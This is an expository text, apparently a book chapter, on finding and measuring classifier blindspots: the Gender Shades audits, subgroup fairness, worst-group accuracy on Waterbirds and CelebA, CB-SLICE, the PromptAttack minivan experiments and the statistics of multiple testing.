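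Darker-skinned women make up 21.3% of all faces, and Microsoft's program failed to classify 20.8% of them as female, compared with 10.7% of all women. Multiplying the group's share of faces by the gap between these error rates gives 0.213 × 0.101, or about 0.022. If a group of women made up only 1% of the faces and the program misclassified all of them, the product would be 0.01 × 0.893, or about 0.009. A test that limits this product can therefore accept a complete failure on a small group while rejecting a partial failure on a large one. Kearns and colleagues weight groups by size because small ones are hard to measure reliably, but the definition of a blindspot doesn't include this weighting.

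Kearns and colleagues can't check every possible set of people, because one of those sets is all the classifier's errors, which isn't a blindspot unless it is coherent. They avoid this by choosing a simple family of subgroups before they look at the errors. They measure simplicity by the VC dimension, the largest number of people that the family's rules can split into members and non-members in every possible way. If the VC dimension is limited and the dataset is large enough, the measured gaps will be close to the true ones for all the subgroups at once.

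The formal family thus determines which subgroups count, as human recognition does for blindspots, but it selects different ones. In one experiment, Kearns and colleagues used 18 protected attributes from a dataset on crime in different communities. They defined each subgroup by a rule that multiplied the attributes by weights, added up the results and included every case above a cut-off. A computer can easily apply such a rule to new data, but few people could say what the members have in common. Conversely, a family built from gender and skin type leaves out "women with short hair", a group anyone can recognise.

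### Why a large family is hard to check

Two attributes with two values each give eight subgroups: four defined by one attribute and four by a combination. A rule that defines a subgroup can require either value of an attribute or ignore it, so d such attributes give 3^d − 1 subgroups. For 18 attributes, that is about 387 million. The data needed grows only roughly in proportion to d, so the main obstacle is searching through the subgroups.

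Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers, no shortcut works in every case. They link the search for an unfairly treated subgroup to a known learning problem, which is to find a rule in the family that predicts the classifier's decisions better than chance from the protected attributes alone. If Black women never get a loan, knowing that an applicant is a Black woman helps to predict the decision. Conversely, a rule that predicts the decisions well picks out a group that the classifier treats differently from other people. A general method for solving either problem would therefore solve the other, and the learning problem is known to be hard even for simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes.

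This result concerns the worst possible data, but ordinary learning methods often do well on real data. In their experiment, Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search for unfairly treated groups. In *Gender Shades*, scoring the eight groups was trivial, and most of the work went into collecting and labelling the faces.

Checking only single attributes can also hide problems that remain after an attempted fix. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which several common methods for making classifiers fairer often met the requirements for single attributes but left large differences between combinations of attributes.

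### What makes the group coherent

Skin colour is harder to label than the attributes in SpotCheck, where the program that draws a square records whether it is striped or solid. Skin colour varies continuously, and lighting changes how it looks in a photograph. A proper Fitzpatrick grading uses a questionnaire and an instrument that measures the skin, but Buolamwini and Gebru had only portraits. The Fitzpatrick scale is also coarse for darker skin, because three of its six types can apply to people perceived as white.

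Gender Shades merged the six skin types into two groups partly so that a grading error of one step would seldom change a person's group. Its choice of countries also left fewer people near the boundary between types III and IV. "Darker-skinned" is therefore easier to apply to these portraits than it would be in a population with many people of those two types.

Later studies have run into the same difficulty. Elobaid counted a model's estimate of skin type as correct if it was within one step of the label, because even dermatologists agree only moderately on skin type. *TrustSkin* (Cabanas, Pedro and Mery, 2025) compared two ways of calculating skin tone from a photograph and found that the more widely used one may miss failures on darker-skinned people. The boundaries of a subgroup can therefore affect whether it counts as a blindspot.

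Buolamwini and Gebru preferred skin type to race because people of the same race can look very different, and because racial categories vary between countries. They had no such alternative for gender, since the programs offered only two labels, and the companies didn't explain whether these meant gender identity or biological sex. Buolamwini and Gebru used "female" and "male" for people perceived as women and men, and acknowledged that this leaves out transgender identities. For *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025), Xiang, Andrews and colleagues asked the people in their photographs for their pronouns instead of guessing their gender.

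Even the best possible classifier would make some mistakes, because a face doesn't always indicate how someone identifies, but this can explain only a minority of the failures on darker-skinned women. A year later, Microsoft's program misclassified just 1.5% of the same group, so nearly all of its earlier errors were avoidable.

"Darker-skinned women" is still a coherent group, because people can apply the description to most new photographs, even if they disagree about some. It is less clear whether the description identifies the cause of the errors. The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked separately at South Africa, where one parliament had members with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker women there and nobody else. The South African sample included only about 27 lighter women,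 but chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may correlate with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were less common in the training data. Hairstyle is one possibility. Xiang and colleagues found that CLIP often got people's gender wrong when their hairstyle didn't fit gender stereotypes, as with long-haired people who use "he". If hairstyle also caused errors in the 2017 programs, "women with short hair" might describe those errors better than "darker-skinned women" does.

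### How the companies responded

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the companies in December 2017. IBM released a new version after 66 days, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about 190. IBM and Microsoft emphasised the role of training data. A follow-up audit in August 2018 tested the new versions on the same portraits and added programs from Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Darker women, May 2017 | Darker women, August 2018 | Lighter men, August 2018 |
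|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |

Judged by the 10-point margin, darker women were no longer a blindspot for Microsoft or Face++. Overall error rates also fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 points at the three companies, so the repairs did not make results worse for other groups. Amazon and Kairos did much worse, which suggests that public criticism had spurred the others to act, though there are no earlier scores to show how much these two had improved. The paper described how to build the set, so the companies could also have collected similar portraits for training. Their programs may therefore have improved less on other kinds of photograph.

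IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker women on its own copy of the test, compared with 17.0% in the follow-up audit. IBM counted only the answers its program gave with more than 99% confidence. Leaving out uncertain answers can hide a blindspot, because a classifier is often less confident on the images it gets wrong. In the original audit, IBM's program was least confident on darker women.

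In June 2020, during protests against racism in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon suspended police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell its own to the police until there was a federal law.

### Recent audits

The 2017 error rates don't describe current software. Elobaid tested four models on gender classification, using two sets of images. The models labelled between 94% and 99% of faces correctly, except that Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal got 48.8% right on one set, no better than guessing. On the other set, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right for 94.2% of women and 99.2% of men, while Google's smaller Gemma 3n did slightly better on women. Each group had only 120 images, so Gemini's 5-point gap comes from 7 mistakes on women and 1 on men. The scores are broken down only by gender, so the models could still do worse on darker-skinned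 women.

Most recent audits concern face matching, where software decides whether two pictures show the same person. Good results on gender classification don't guarantee good results on face matching. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that many matching programs wrongly matched African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, with the highest rates often for African American women. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that demographic differences persist in NIST's latest tests. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), the model with the best overall accuracy on one set of faces also had the largest differences between ethnic groups.

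The British police search a national database of about 19 million photographs with software from the company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured how often a search returned a false match for someone who wasn't in the database. With a matching threshold of 0.8, this happened in 3.8% of searches for women and 5.5% of searches for Black people. For Black women the rate was 9.9%, and for Black men it was 0.4%, which is lower than the 1.5% for men as a whole. The 5.5% figure therefore averages two very different rates and describes neither Black women nor Black men well. The test included only 60 Black women, many of whom appeared in several photographs, so their exact rate is less certain than the number of searches might suggest.

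Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated the false matches, but the software then missed more people who were in the database. It found 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people, a gap that a developer who checked only false matches would not have seen.

Cognitec replied that later versions had greatly reduced the bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. In the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, officials emphasised that trained staff review every possible match and said they had asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The government has also bought replacement software from another company, Idemia. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that this software can run at settings with no significant differences between demographic groups.

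Darker-skinned women are not always the group that software handles worst. Xiang and colleagues collected 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, and used them to test software on eight tasks, such as finding faces and tracing the outlines of people. The largest gaps were between groups defined by several attributes together, but the worst group depended on the program. The face detector RetinaFace did worst on African men with type II skin, while another, MTCNN, did worst on European men with type IV skin and best on African women with type II skin.

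Xiang and colleagues combined pronouns, age, detailed ancestry and skin type, which gave them 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each. When comparing the best and worst groups, they used only groups with at least ten people and required stronger evidence because they were making so many comparisons.

Many face datasets still have too few darker-skinned people for such a test. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to estimate skin tones on a ten-step scale in several widely used datasets and found that none, including those designed for testing fairness, had a substantial share of the five darkest tones.

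## Blond men in a hair-colour classifier: how finely to divide a failing group

Researchers who study spurious correlations usually build their groups by crossing the label with one other attribute. In a common example, a network classifies people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, as blond or not blond. Only 6% of the blond people in the training images are men, so the network can do well by partly using signs of gender, such as lipstick or a beard. It then misclassifies many blond men as not blond.

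### Four groups from a label and an attribute

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, formed one group for each pairing of a label with a value of the attribute. Two hair colours (blond and not blond) and two genders give four groups. They also created Waterbirds, the set of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In its training images, 95% of waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of landbirds have land. *SAGE* (2026) lists the size of every group:

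| CelebA group | Training images | Waterbirds group | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | Landbirds on land | 3,498 |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | Landbirds on water | 184 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | Waterbirds on land | 56 |

Suppose a network missed every blond man and got all the other CelebA photographs right. Its accuracy would be 98% on men, 94% on blond people and 99% overall, so none of these scores would reveal the problem. Calling the blindspot "men" or "blond people" would also be misleading, because a network that uses gender as a clue does especially well on dark-haired men and does well on blond women. Only "blond men" describes the people for whom the clue suggests the wrong answer.

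Waterbirds has two rare groups, but CelebA has only one, blond men. In CelebA, 24% of women and 2% of men are blond, so looking like a man is strong evidence against blond hair, while looking like a woman is weak evidence for it.

One of the crossed attributes is the label, so the natural comparison for blond men is blond women, who belong to the same class. The groups therefore fit the within-class definition of a blindspot. But, as with chest drains, someone has to suspect that gender matters before dividing the images by it.

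### Worst-group accuracy

Researchers usually summarise such a test by the lowest of the group scores. If G is the set of groups, the worst-group accuracy of a classifier f is

WGA(f) = min over g in G of accuracy(f, g).

Low accuracy on one group doesn't by itself indicate a blindspot, because accuracy may be equally low in every group. Papers therefore normally report the average accuracy as well.

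Ordinary training reduces the average loss over all images, so 1,387 blond men out of 162,770 people have little influence on it. Sagawa and colleagues instead used a method called group DRO (short for distributionally robust optimisation), which looks for the network f that minimises

max over g in G of (average loss of f on group g).

The method keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high. Images from groups with large weights then change the network more.

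At first this made no difference on CelebA. With standard settings, both kinds of training gave a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. The networks were large enough to fit almost every training image, including those of blond men, so almost no loss was left to reduce in any group. But they had apparently memorised the blond men in the training set without learning to recognise blond hair on men in new images.

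Sagawa and colleagues then made memorising harder, either by penalising large internal numbers or by stopping the training early. With the penalty, ordinary training sacrificed the blond men for the sake of the average and scored 37.8% on the worst group, while group DRO scored 86.7%. These were the results on test images when they chose the best settings for each method:

| Dataset and training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
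|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ordinary | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| CelebA, equal sampling from each group | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Waterbirds, ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Waterbirds, equal sampling from each group | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

On CelebA, group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group by 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 2. The averages for Waterbirds weight each group by its share of the training images. The Waterbirds test set deliberately contains many more birds on mismatched backgrounds, since otherwise there would be too few to measure accuracy on them.

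### The same tests in 2025 and 2026

Both datasets remain standard benchmarks, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still includes group DRO for comparison. But newer methods do better. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) lists worst-group accuracies of up to 93.5% on Waterbirds and 92.0% on CelebA for methods that use group labels. Its own method infers the groups and reaches 90.8% on Waterbirds and 91.8% on CelebA. The CelebA figure is within a point of the method's average accuracy, so the blindspot has practically gone. The method still relies on some group labels, because the team used worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set to choose which version of the network to test.

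In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trains networks on images edited so that the misleading clue no longer predicts the label, for example by replacing the background. When the edits came from the benchmark's own tools, this did better on Waterbirds than methods that use group labels. It worked less well when an image generator made the edits.

Networks that have not been trained to avoid the blindspot still have it. A baseline in Zhao and colleagues' study scored 75.0% on the worst group in Waterbirds and 67.4% on the worst group in CelebA. A version of CLIP tested in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), with no training on the task, classified 75.3% of Waterbirds images correctly on average but only 47.2% in the worst group. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) reports that when models like CLIP classify hair colour in CelebA, the worst group is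 still typically blond men.

A repair method that works on one of these benchmarks may not work as well on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared 22 methods and found only a mild correlation between their scores on Waterbirds and CelebA, although both datasets passed its validity tests.

### Looking inside the group

All of these scores treat blond men as one group, but blond men differ in age, hairstyle and other ways, and a network might reliably recognise some kinds and miss others. Konforti and colleagues look for such differences using a concept bottleneck model, the type of network they also trained to add handwritten digits. The first part of the model estimates the probability that each concept in a list, such as "eyeglasses" or "rosy cheeks", is present in the image. The second part predicts the label from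 those concepts alone, so a person can change a concept by hand and see how this affects the label.

Their CelebA network predicts whether a person is a man or a woman, rather than hair colour. It uses the other 39 attributes as concepts, including blond hair. The link between hair and gender now causes errors in the opposite direction, because blond hair suggests a woman, so blond men are again a failing group.

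CB-SLICE, their search method, starts from the images that the network misclassified. It first looks for the concepts most likely to be responsible. For each image and each concept i, it calculates

T_i = (1 − c_i) × D(y₀, y) + c_i × D(y₁, y),

where c_i is the estimated probability that the concept is present and y is the network's prediction. y₀ and y₁ are the predictions after someone sets the concept to "absent" or "present", and D measures how much the prediction changes (it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The score is high when the network is unsure about a concept that matters for the label. It is low for a concept that the network gets wrong with complete confidence, which could be a weakness. CB-SLICE averages the scores over the errors in each class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class.

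The next step is to cluster the errors by the network's confidence in those concepts. Each cluster is a candidate group. The clustering also favours groups whose members share the same true and predicted concepts, so it tends to separate people whose blond hair the network detected from those whose blond hair it missed.

To describe a candidate group, CB-SLICE changes one concept at a time and measures how much each change affects an image's membership of the group. The concepts with the largest effect become the group's keywords. Each keyword also records whether the network predicted that the concept was present or absent, and whether that prediction was correct.

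Konforti and colleagues tested two ways of training the concept network. For each known failing group in CelebA, they took the best-matching candidate group and checked the ten images that fitted that candidate best. On average, 92% of these images belonged to the known group when they trained the network's two parts one after the other, and 84% when they trained them together. Domino scored 63% and 64% on the same networks. Across all images in the matching candidate groups, CB-SLICE's share was 66% for both networks.

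Blond men are a much worse blindspot for the concept networks than for an ordinary one:

| Network | Blond men | Other men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 98.9% | 3 points |
| Concept network, parts trained in turn | 76.9% | 96.6% | 20 points |
| Concept network, parts trained together | 69.8% | 97.0% | 27 points |

The ordinary network can use anything in the photograph, but the concept networks must predict a person's gender from 39 yes-or-no answers. Most of the blindspot that CB-SLICE explains therefore comes from the type of network it requires. Konforti and colleagues suggest training a concept network specifically to analyse a dataset, but that network may not fail in the same way as the classifier a developer plans to use.

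### A misread feature or a rare combination

A concept network can fail because it gets a concept wrong. When adding digits, for example, it sometimes classified a 3 on the right as a 2, and so gave 5 as the sum of two threes. Its mistakes on landbirds that it classified as medium-sized were of the same kind. The remedy is to train it to recognise the concept better, perhaps with more images of threes that look like twos.

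In other candidate groups, the network predicted all the keyword concepts correctly and still gave the wrong label. One such group in CelebA was blond men without a big nose. The network recognised both features but labelled the men as women. About 1.5% of men had this combination, compared with 22% of women. Konforti and colleagues conclude that the network had too few examples of such men, in which case the remedy is to collect more photographs of them.

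Their explanation needs a small correction. The network predicts the label with a single layer that adds up a weight for each concept, so it can't learn a separate rule for blond hair combined with a smaller nose. Each feature probably counts as evidence for "woman", and together they outweigh the evidence for "man". More photographs of these men could still help by reducing the weight on both features, but this would also change the network's predictions for other people.

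The failing group is worth dividing because its two parts need different remedies. But the division depends on having the right concepts. CelebA has no label for long hair, so if the network took some blond men for women because of their long hair, CB-SLICE could only describe those men by other features.

### The case for smaller groups

Konforti and colleagues suggest that "blond men" might cover several distinct failures, and give young men and men with rosy cheeks as examples. A developer who knew that the failures were concentrated among rosy-cheeked men could collect photographs of such men specifically. But the paper gives no separate accuracy for either group, and the two groups overlap.

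Smaller groups can also reveal damage done by a repair. Suppose a hair-colour network adds up evidence for "blond", and a positive total means "yes". Blond hair counts for 1 point. Make-up and long hair each add 2 points if present and subtract 2 if absent. For blond men without make-up, the totals are:

| Blond men without make-up | Before the repair | After removing the effect of hair length |
|---|---|---|
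| Long hair | 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 (right) | 1 − 2 = −1 (wrong) |
| Short hair | 1 − 2 − 2 = −3 (wrong) | 1 − 2 = −1 (wrong) |

The repair removes one misleading clue, but the network now misses long-haired men it used to recognise, because their long hair had compensated for their lack of make-up. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect. Alavi proves that, in a simplified model like this one, removing a clue never lowers the worst-group accuracy over all combinations of clues but can lower the accuracy on individual groups. Someone who measured accuracy only on "blond men" as a whole would see it fall without knowing why. Once the effect of make-up is also removed, the total is 1 for both groups and the network classifies them all correctly.

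### The case for larger groups

As a group is divided, the subgroups soon have too few images for a reliable measure of accuracy. CelebA's validation set, where Konforti and colleagues searched for failures, has 182 blond men. The network with the lower score misclassified about 55 of them, which is an accuracy of about 70%. The standard error of that figure is about 3 percentage points, but it would be about 10 for a subgroup of 20 men with the same accuracy.

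Small groups can also appear to differ by chance. Suppose the network is right for 70% of blond men whatever their other features, and someone compares the 36 who have some attribute with the 146 who don't. A gap of 17 points or more would appear about one time in twenty. If the other 38 attributes all divided the men in these proportions, about two of them would show such a gap even though none affected accuracy. CB-SLICE partly guards against this by giving small candidate groups lower priority, but that changes only the order in which people look at them.

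Search methods also need a rule for when to stop dividing. For CelebA, Konforti and colleagues used 16 candidate groups for one concept network and 8 for the other, the numbers for which group membership best predicted the concepts. *UDIS* (Krishnakumar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) builds a tree by repeatedly merging the most similar clusters of images, then cuts it where images are closest to others in their own cluster relative to those in the nearest other cluster. It also limits clusters to between 5 and 100 images so that people can view them easily. A failing group of 182 images would therefore be split into at least two clusters, however similar its members were.

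### How the score favours an answer

Homogeneity, the score that Konforti and colleagues prefer, is the blindspot precision of the candidate group that best matches a known group. Completeness, the alternative, resembles blindspot recall but doesn't combine candidate groups. A simple version is the largest share of the known group that any one candidate contains. Suppose a network misclassifies 60 blond men, and different searches return the following:

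| Result of the search | Homogeneity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| One group with all 60 blond men and 20 other people | 75% | 100% |
| Six groups of 10 blond men | 100% | 17% |
| 60 groups of one blond man each | 100% | 2% |

Homogeneity never falls when a search divides a group further, and completeness never falls when it merges groups. Choosing either one therefore largely determines in advance whether small or large groups will score better. Under Plumb and colleagues' measures, which do combine matching groups, the six small groups would get full recall. The single large group would get zero recall, because its precision is 75% and the measures require 80%.

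A search that divided the 60 men into six groups at random would also score 100% for homogeneity, because every group would contain only blond men. The score is therefore not evidence that there was any reason to separate them.

A better way to decide is to apply the definition of a blindspot again within the group. If the network recognises 50% of blond men with rosy cheeks and 75% of the others, and the gap persists on new photographs, then the rosy-cheeked men are a narrower blindspot. If it recognises 70% of both, adding "with rosy cheeks" is no more useful than adding "on sofas" was for a network that did equally badly on all dogs. CB-SLICE can't make this comparison by itself because it clusters only the errors. Young men may be common among the misclassified blond men only because many of the blond men in CelebA are young.

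### Finer groups in training

Sagawa and colleagues tried training with more groups than they needed. They replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person wore lipstick, and added four attributes irrelevant to the problem, such as smiling and eyeglasses. Crossing all five with hair colour gave 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they trained on those four groups and 37.8% with ordinary training. The 8-point loss may be due to the extra groups, or to lipstick being an imperfect substitute for gender.

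In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations more clearly. They used four datasets, including a version of the CelebA hair-colour task in which gender matched hair colour in 87.5% of the training images. The strength of this link differed between smiling and non-smiling people. They trained networks with different groupings and tested them on images without the link.

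Randomly splitting each of the four groups in two made no significant difference. Merging the four groups into two, one for images that fitted the misleading link and one for images that didn't, worked about as well as using all four. But grouping by the second attribute alone gave worse results than ordinary training in 10 of 16 experiments across the datasets, even though the networks' accuracy differed between those groups.

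This is because reweighting groups can weaken a misleading link only if the groups separate the images that fit the link from those that don't. Alloula and colleagues calculated how far the training data would still be from data without the link after the best possible reweighting. The distance, again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 0.527 with no reweighting, and grouping by smiling left it unchanged. Grouping by hair colour and gender reduced it to 0.113. Adding smiling reduced it to zero, because the strength of the link depended on whether people smiled.

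## Orange minivans in snowy forests: a blindspot that needs several features at once

Dividing a group by more and more features soon leaves too few photographs to test. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs per class, so it may well contain no orange minivan in a snowy forest. Metzen and colleagues avoid this problem by generating the images. Their search method, PromptAttack, describes a subgroup in words, uses an image generator to make pictures that fit the description, and checks how a classifier labels them. They found that several ImageNet classifiers often mistake rear views of small orange minivans in snowy forests for snowplows.

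### 18,720 kinds of minivan

The descriptions vary along five dimensions:

| Dimension | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | Centre, side, front, rear | 4 |
| Size | Unspecified, small, large, huge | 4 |
| Colour | Unspecified, or one of 12 colours | 13 |
| Weather | Unspecified, rainy, snowy, lightning, foggy, sunny | 6 |
| Background | Unspecified, or one of 14, such as forest, street or people | 15 |

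Multiplying the numbers gives 18,720 descriptions. Some of them overlap, since a description that leaves the colour unspecified also covers orange minivans.

Naming the features greatly changes what the generator produces. In a preliminary test, Metzen and colleagues defined 100 kinds of car by colour, background and type. When they asked only for "a car", at least one kind made up less than 0.01% of the images. When they asked for each kind equally often, every kind made up at least 0.5%. CLIP classified about 89% of these images as the kind requested.

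### Covering every combination of three values

With 16 images per description, testing all the minivans would take about 300,000 images. Metzen and colleagues used combinatorial testing, a technique from software engineering that skips most of the full descriptions but still covers every combination of a few values. Suppose minivans are orange or white, in snow or sun, and seen from the front or rear. That makes eight kinds, but four are enough to cover every pair of values:

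- orange, snow, rear
- orange, sun, front
- white, snow, front
- white, sun, rear

The first description would catch a classifier that fails on all orange minivans in snow, but a failure limited to front views of them would go undetected because the list doesn't include that combination of three values.

From the full set of minivan descriptions, Metzen and colleagues chose a list that covers every combination of three values. There are 4,618 such combinations, but each description contains ten of them. Colour, weather and background alone have 13 × 6 × 15 = 1,170 combinations, and each description contains only one of these, so the list needs at least 1,170 descriptions. Theirs had 1,230, or 6.6% of the full set.

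*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the share of valid combinations of t values that appear in a set. For the 1,230 minivans, coverage is 100% for combinations of three values but at most 41% for combinations of four. A failure that needs four particular values would therefore probably go untested. Covering all combinations of four would take at least 4,680 descriptions.

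NIST reports that one or two factors cause most failures in ordinary software, and that progressively fewer failures need three or more. It also reports that, in several studies, testing all combinations of four to six values caught every fault that exhaustive testing did. Image classifiers may not follow this pattern, because a program often fails when particular conditions lead to a faulty line of code, while a classifier weighs evidence from the whole picture.

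### From minivan to snowplow

Metzen and colleagues tested five ImageNet classifiers, none newer than 2022. All of them confidently recognised minivans generated from a neutral description. The researchers then looked for the descriptions that gave each classifier the highest median confidence in a particular wrong class. For "snowplow", these were:

| Classifier | Description | Median confidence in "snowplow" |
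|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Rear view, small, orange, snowy forest | 0.317 |
| ViT-L/32 | Rear view, small, orange, snowy forest | 0.285 |
| ViT-B/16 | Rear view, small, orange, snowy forest | 0.275 |
| ResNet50 | Centre view, large, black, snowy street | 0.187 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Front view, huge, purple, snowy field | 0.129 |

They examined ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, more closely. Starting from plain rear views, they changed the size, colour, weather or background one at a time, and the model consistently classified the images as minivans. When they made all the changes together, it classified 300 of 1,000 images as snowplows. Its recall on this group is therefore about 30 points lower than on the plain rear views, so the group counts as a blindspot even with a 20-point margin. A developer who tested one feature at a time would have missed it, just as testing demographic attributes separately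 can miss a failure on a pair of them.

Metzen and colleagues suggest three reasons for the error. Snowplows appear in snowy forests more often than minivans do, they are more often orange, and a rear view doesn't show whether the vehicle has a plow on the front. These reasons are plausible, but Metzen and colleagues didn't check them against ImageNet's training photographs. The last one doesn't fit ConvNeXt-B, whose strongest description was a front view, although its confidence in "snowplow" was low.

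### How many features the error needs

To find out which dimensions matter, Metzen and colleagues used a functional analysis of variance. Let s be a description's median confidence in "snowplow", and let U be a set of dimensions, such as colour and weather. The analysis measures how much of the variation in s the dimensions in U can explain:

share(U) = Var(average of s for each combination of values in U) / Var(s),

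where Var is the variance. A share near 1 means that these dimensions are almost enough to predict s. For mistakes with police vans, background and colour together had a high share. For snowplows, explaining most of the variation took at least three dimensions.

This shows that three or more features matter, but not that they have to occur together. If three independent features each added the same amount to s, any two would explain two thirds of its variation and all three would explain all of it. The experiment with single changes is better evidence that the error needs a combination.

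Even so, the features' effects may simply add up, as they probably did for the blond men without a big nose. Suppose the evidence for "snowplow" starts 5 points behind the evidence for "minivan", and "small", "orange", "snowy" and "forest" each add 1.5 points. Any three of them leave "snowplow" half a point behind, but all four put it a point ahead. The error then appears only when all four features are present, although each contributes separately. Weakening the effect of any one feature could fix it.

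The published results also leave open whether a shorter description would be enough. Metzen and colleagues don't report results for any of the six pairs of changes or the four sets of three. If orange paint and snow were enough, "orange minivans in snow" would be a better description, and photographs of such minivans would be easier to collect. The original search can't settle this because nearly every one of the 1,170 combinations of colour, weather and background appeared in only one of its 1,230 descriptions, with a single viewpoint and size.

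*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, a search tool for data in tables. To keep descriptions short, the tool reports a group only if no description using fewer of the same features also passes its tests. Applying this rule to the minivans would require generating images for the missing pairs and sets of three features.

### Checking that the images show minivans

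Metzen and colleagues compared classifiers on the same generated images of orange minivans in snow. VGG16 called 25% of them snowplows, but ConvNeXt-B only 1%. They use this difference to argue against the possibility that the image generator had drawn things that look like snowplows, which would make the classifier's answer reasonable and the error unavoidable. If many of the images had really shown snowplows, ConvNeXt-B should have labelled more of them that way.

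They also searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images, for real photographs, using CLIP and then their own judgement to pick the 16 that best matched the description. The classifiers classified between 6 and 8 of them as snowplows, so the error isn't just a product of generated images.

ConvNeXt-B made the mistake on 6 of the 16 real photographs, or 38%. The sample is small, but a model with a 1% error rate would be very unlikely to make that many mistakes by chance. The generated images may have been too easy, since many of those requested as rear views show the side of the vehicle, which may make a minivan easier to recognise. The real photographs may also have been difficult in ways the description doesn't mention. Metzen and colleagues report no comparison with real photographs of other minivans, so the size of the gap on real images is unknown.

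### Finding blindspots by chance

A search through 1,230 descriptions will turn up some high error rates by luck. Suppose a researcher tests each description for a raised error rate, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. About 60 descriptions would then look like blindspots even if the classifier did equally well on all of them. *Context-Aware Testing* (2024) gives the probability of at least one false alarm in m independent tests as

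1 − (1 − α)^m,

where α is the false-alarm rate of a single test. With α at 5%, Chung and colleagues calculate a probability of 34% for just eight tests. For 1,230 tests, a false alarm is practically certain.

PromptAttack ranks descriptions instead of testing each one, but luck can also affect the ranking. If a classifier got 10% of minivans wrong, whatever their colour or surroundings, about 21 of the 1,230 descriptions would still show at least five errors in their 16 images, an apparent error rate of 31% or more. The descriptions at the top of the list would look like blindspots only by chance.

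A stricter test would remove most of these false alarms, but it would also miss real blindspots. A common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. In this example, a description would then need at least nine errors in 16 images to be flagged, and a group with a true error rate of 30% would have that many less than 3% of the time. *Context-Aware Testing* describes the same trade-off.

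It is better to test the most promising descriptions again on fresh images. If the true error rate were 10%, a new set of 1,000 images would contain about 100 errors, and 300 would be virtually impossible. The result for ViT-B/16 passes this test easily. Retesting the top 50 descriptions on 400 new images each would take only 20,000 images, about as many as the first search.

Searches without such checks can return many false patterns. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for patterns in what other models produce, such as which requests lead an image generator to draw cats of a certain colour. When the searching model judged for itself what counted as a pattern, between about 40% and 95% of its finds were false. They estimated this by testing each find on 100 new queries.

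Adding a statistical test with new data lowered the rate of false finds to around the 10% target. It also reduced the number of true finds by 36% on average, because the search used part of its fixed query budget for testing. DISCO, the paper's method, allocates the budget more flexibly and found more true patterns than comparable methods with the same guarantee. These experiments concerned generative models, but a search for blindspots in a classifier also has to divide its images between exploring and checking.

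### When the words don't fit the pictures

Testing on fresh images from the same generator can't reveal that the generator depicts a description incorrectly. For four of the five classifiers, the description that most often led to confusion with pickup trucks was a front view of a minivan "in front of sunny people". But Metzen and colleagues found that many of the misclassified images had no people in them. The classifiers do fail on images generated from this description, but "minivans with people" doesn't describe those images accurately.

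Similarly, ResNet50 often mistook large green minivans near a house in "lightning" for police vans. The generator had usually drawn a well-lit scene instead of a thunderstorm.

The same problem arose in an experiment with 12,150 descriptions of people. One classifier, forced to choose between "human" and "ape", chose "ape" for up to 25% of the images generated for some groups, including old African men with long hair. This error would be offensive in any product, so a developer would want to know exactly when it occurs. But the images for this group looked much alike and didn't represent such men well, so Metzen and colleagues presume that the failing group is narrower than its description.

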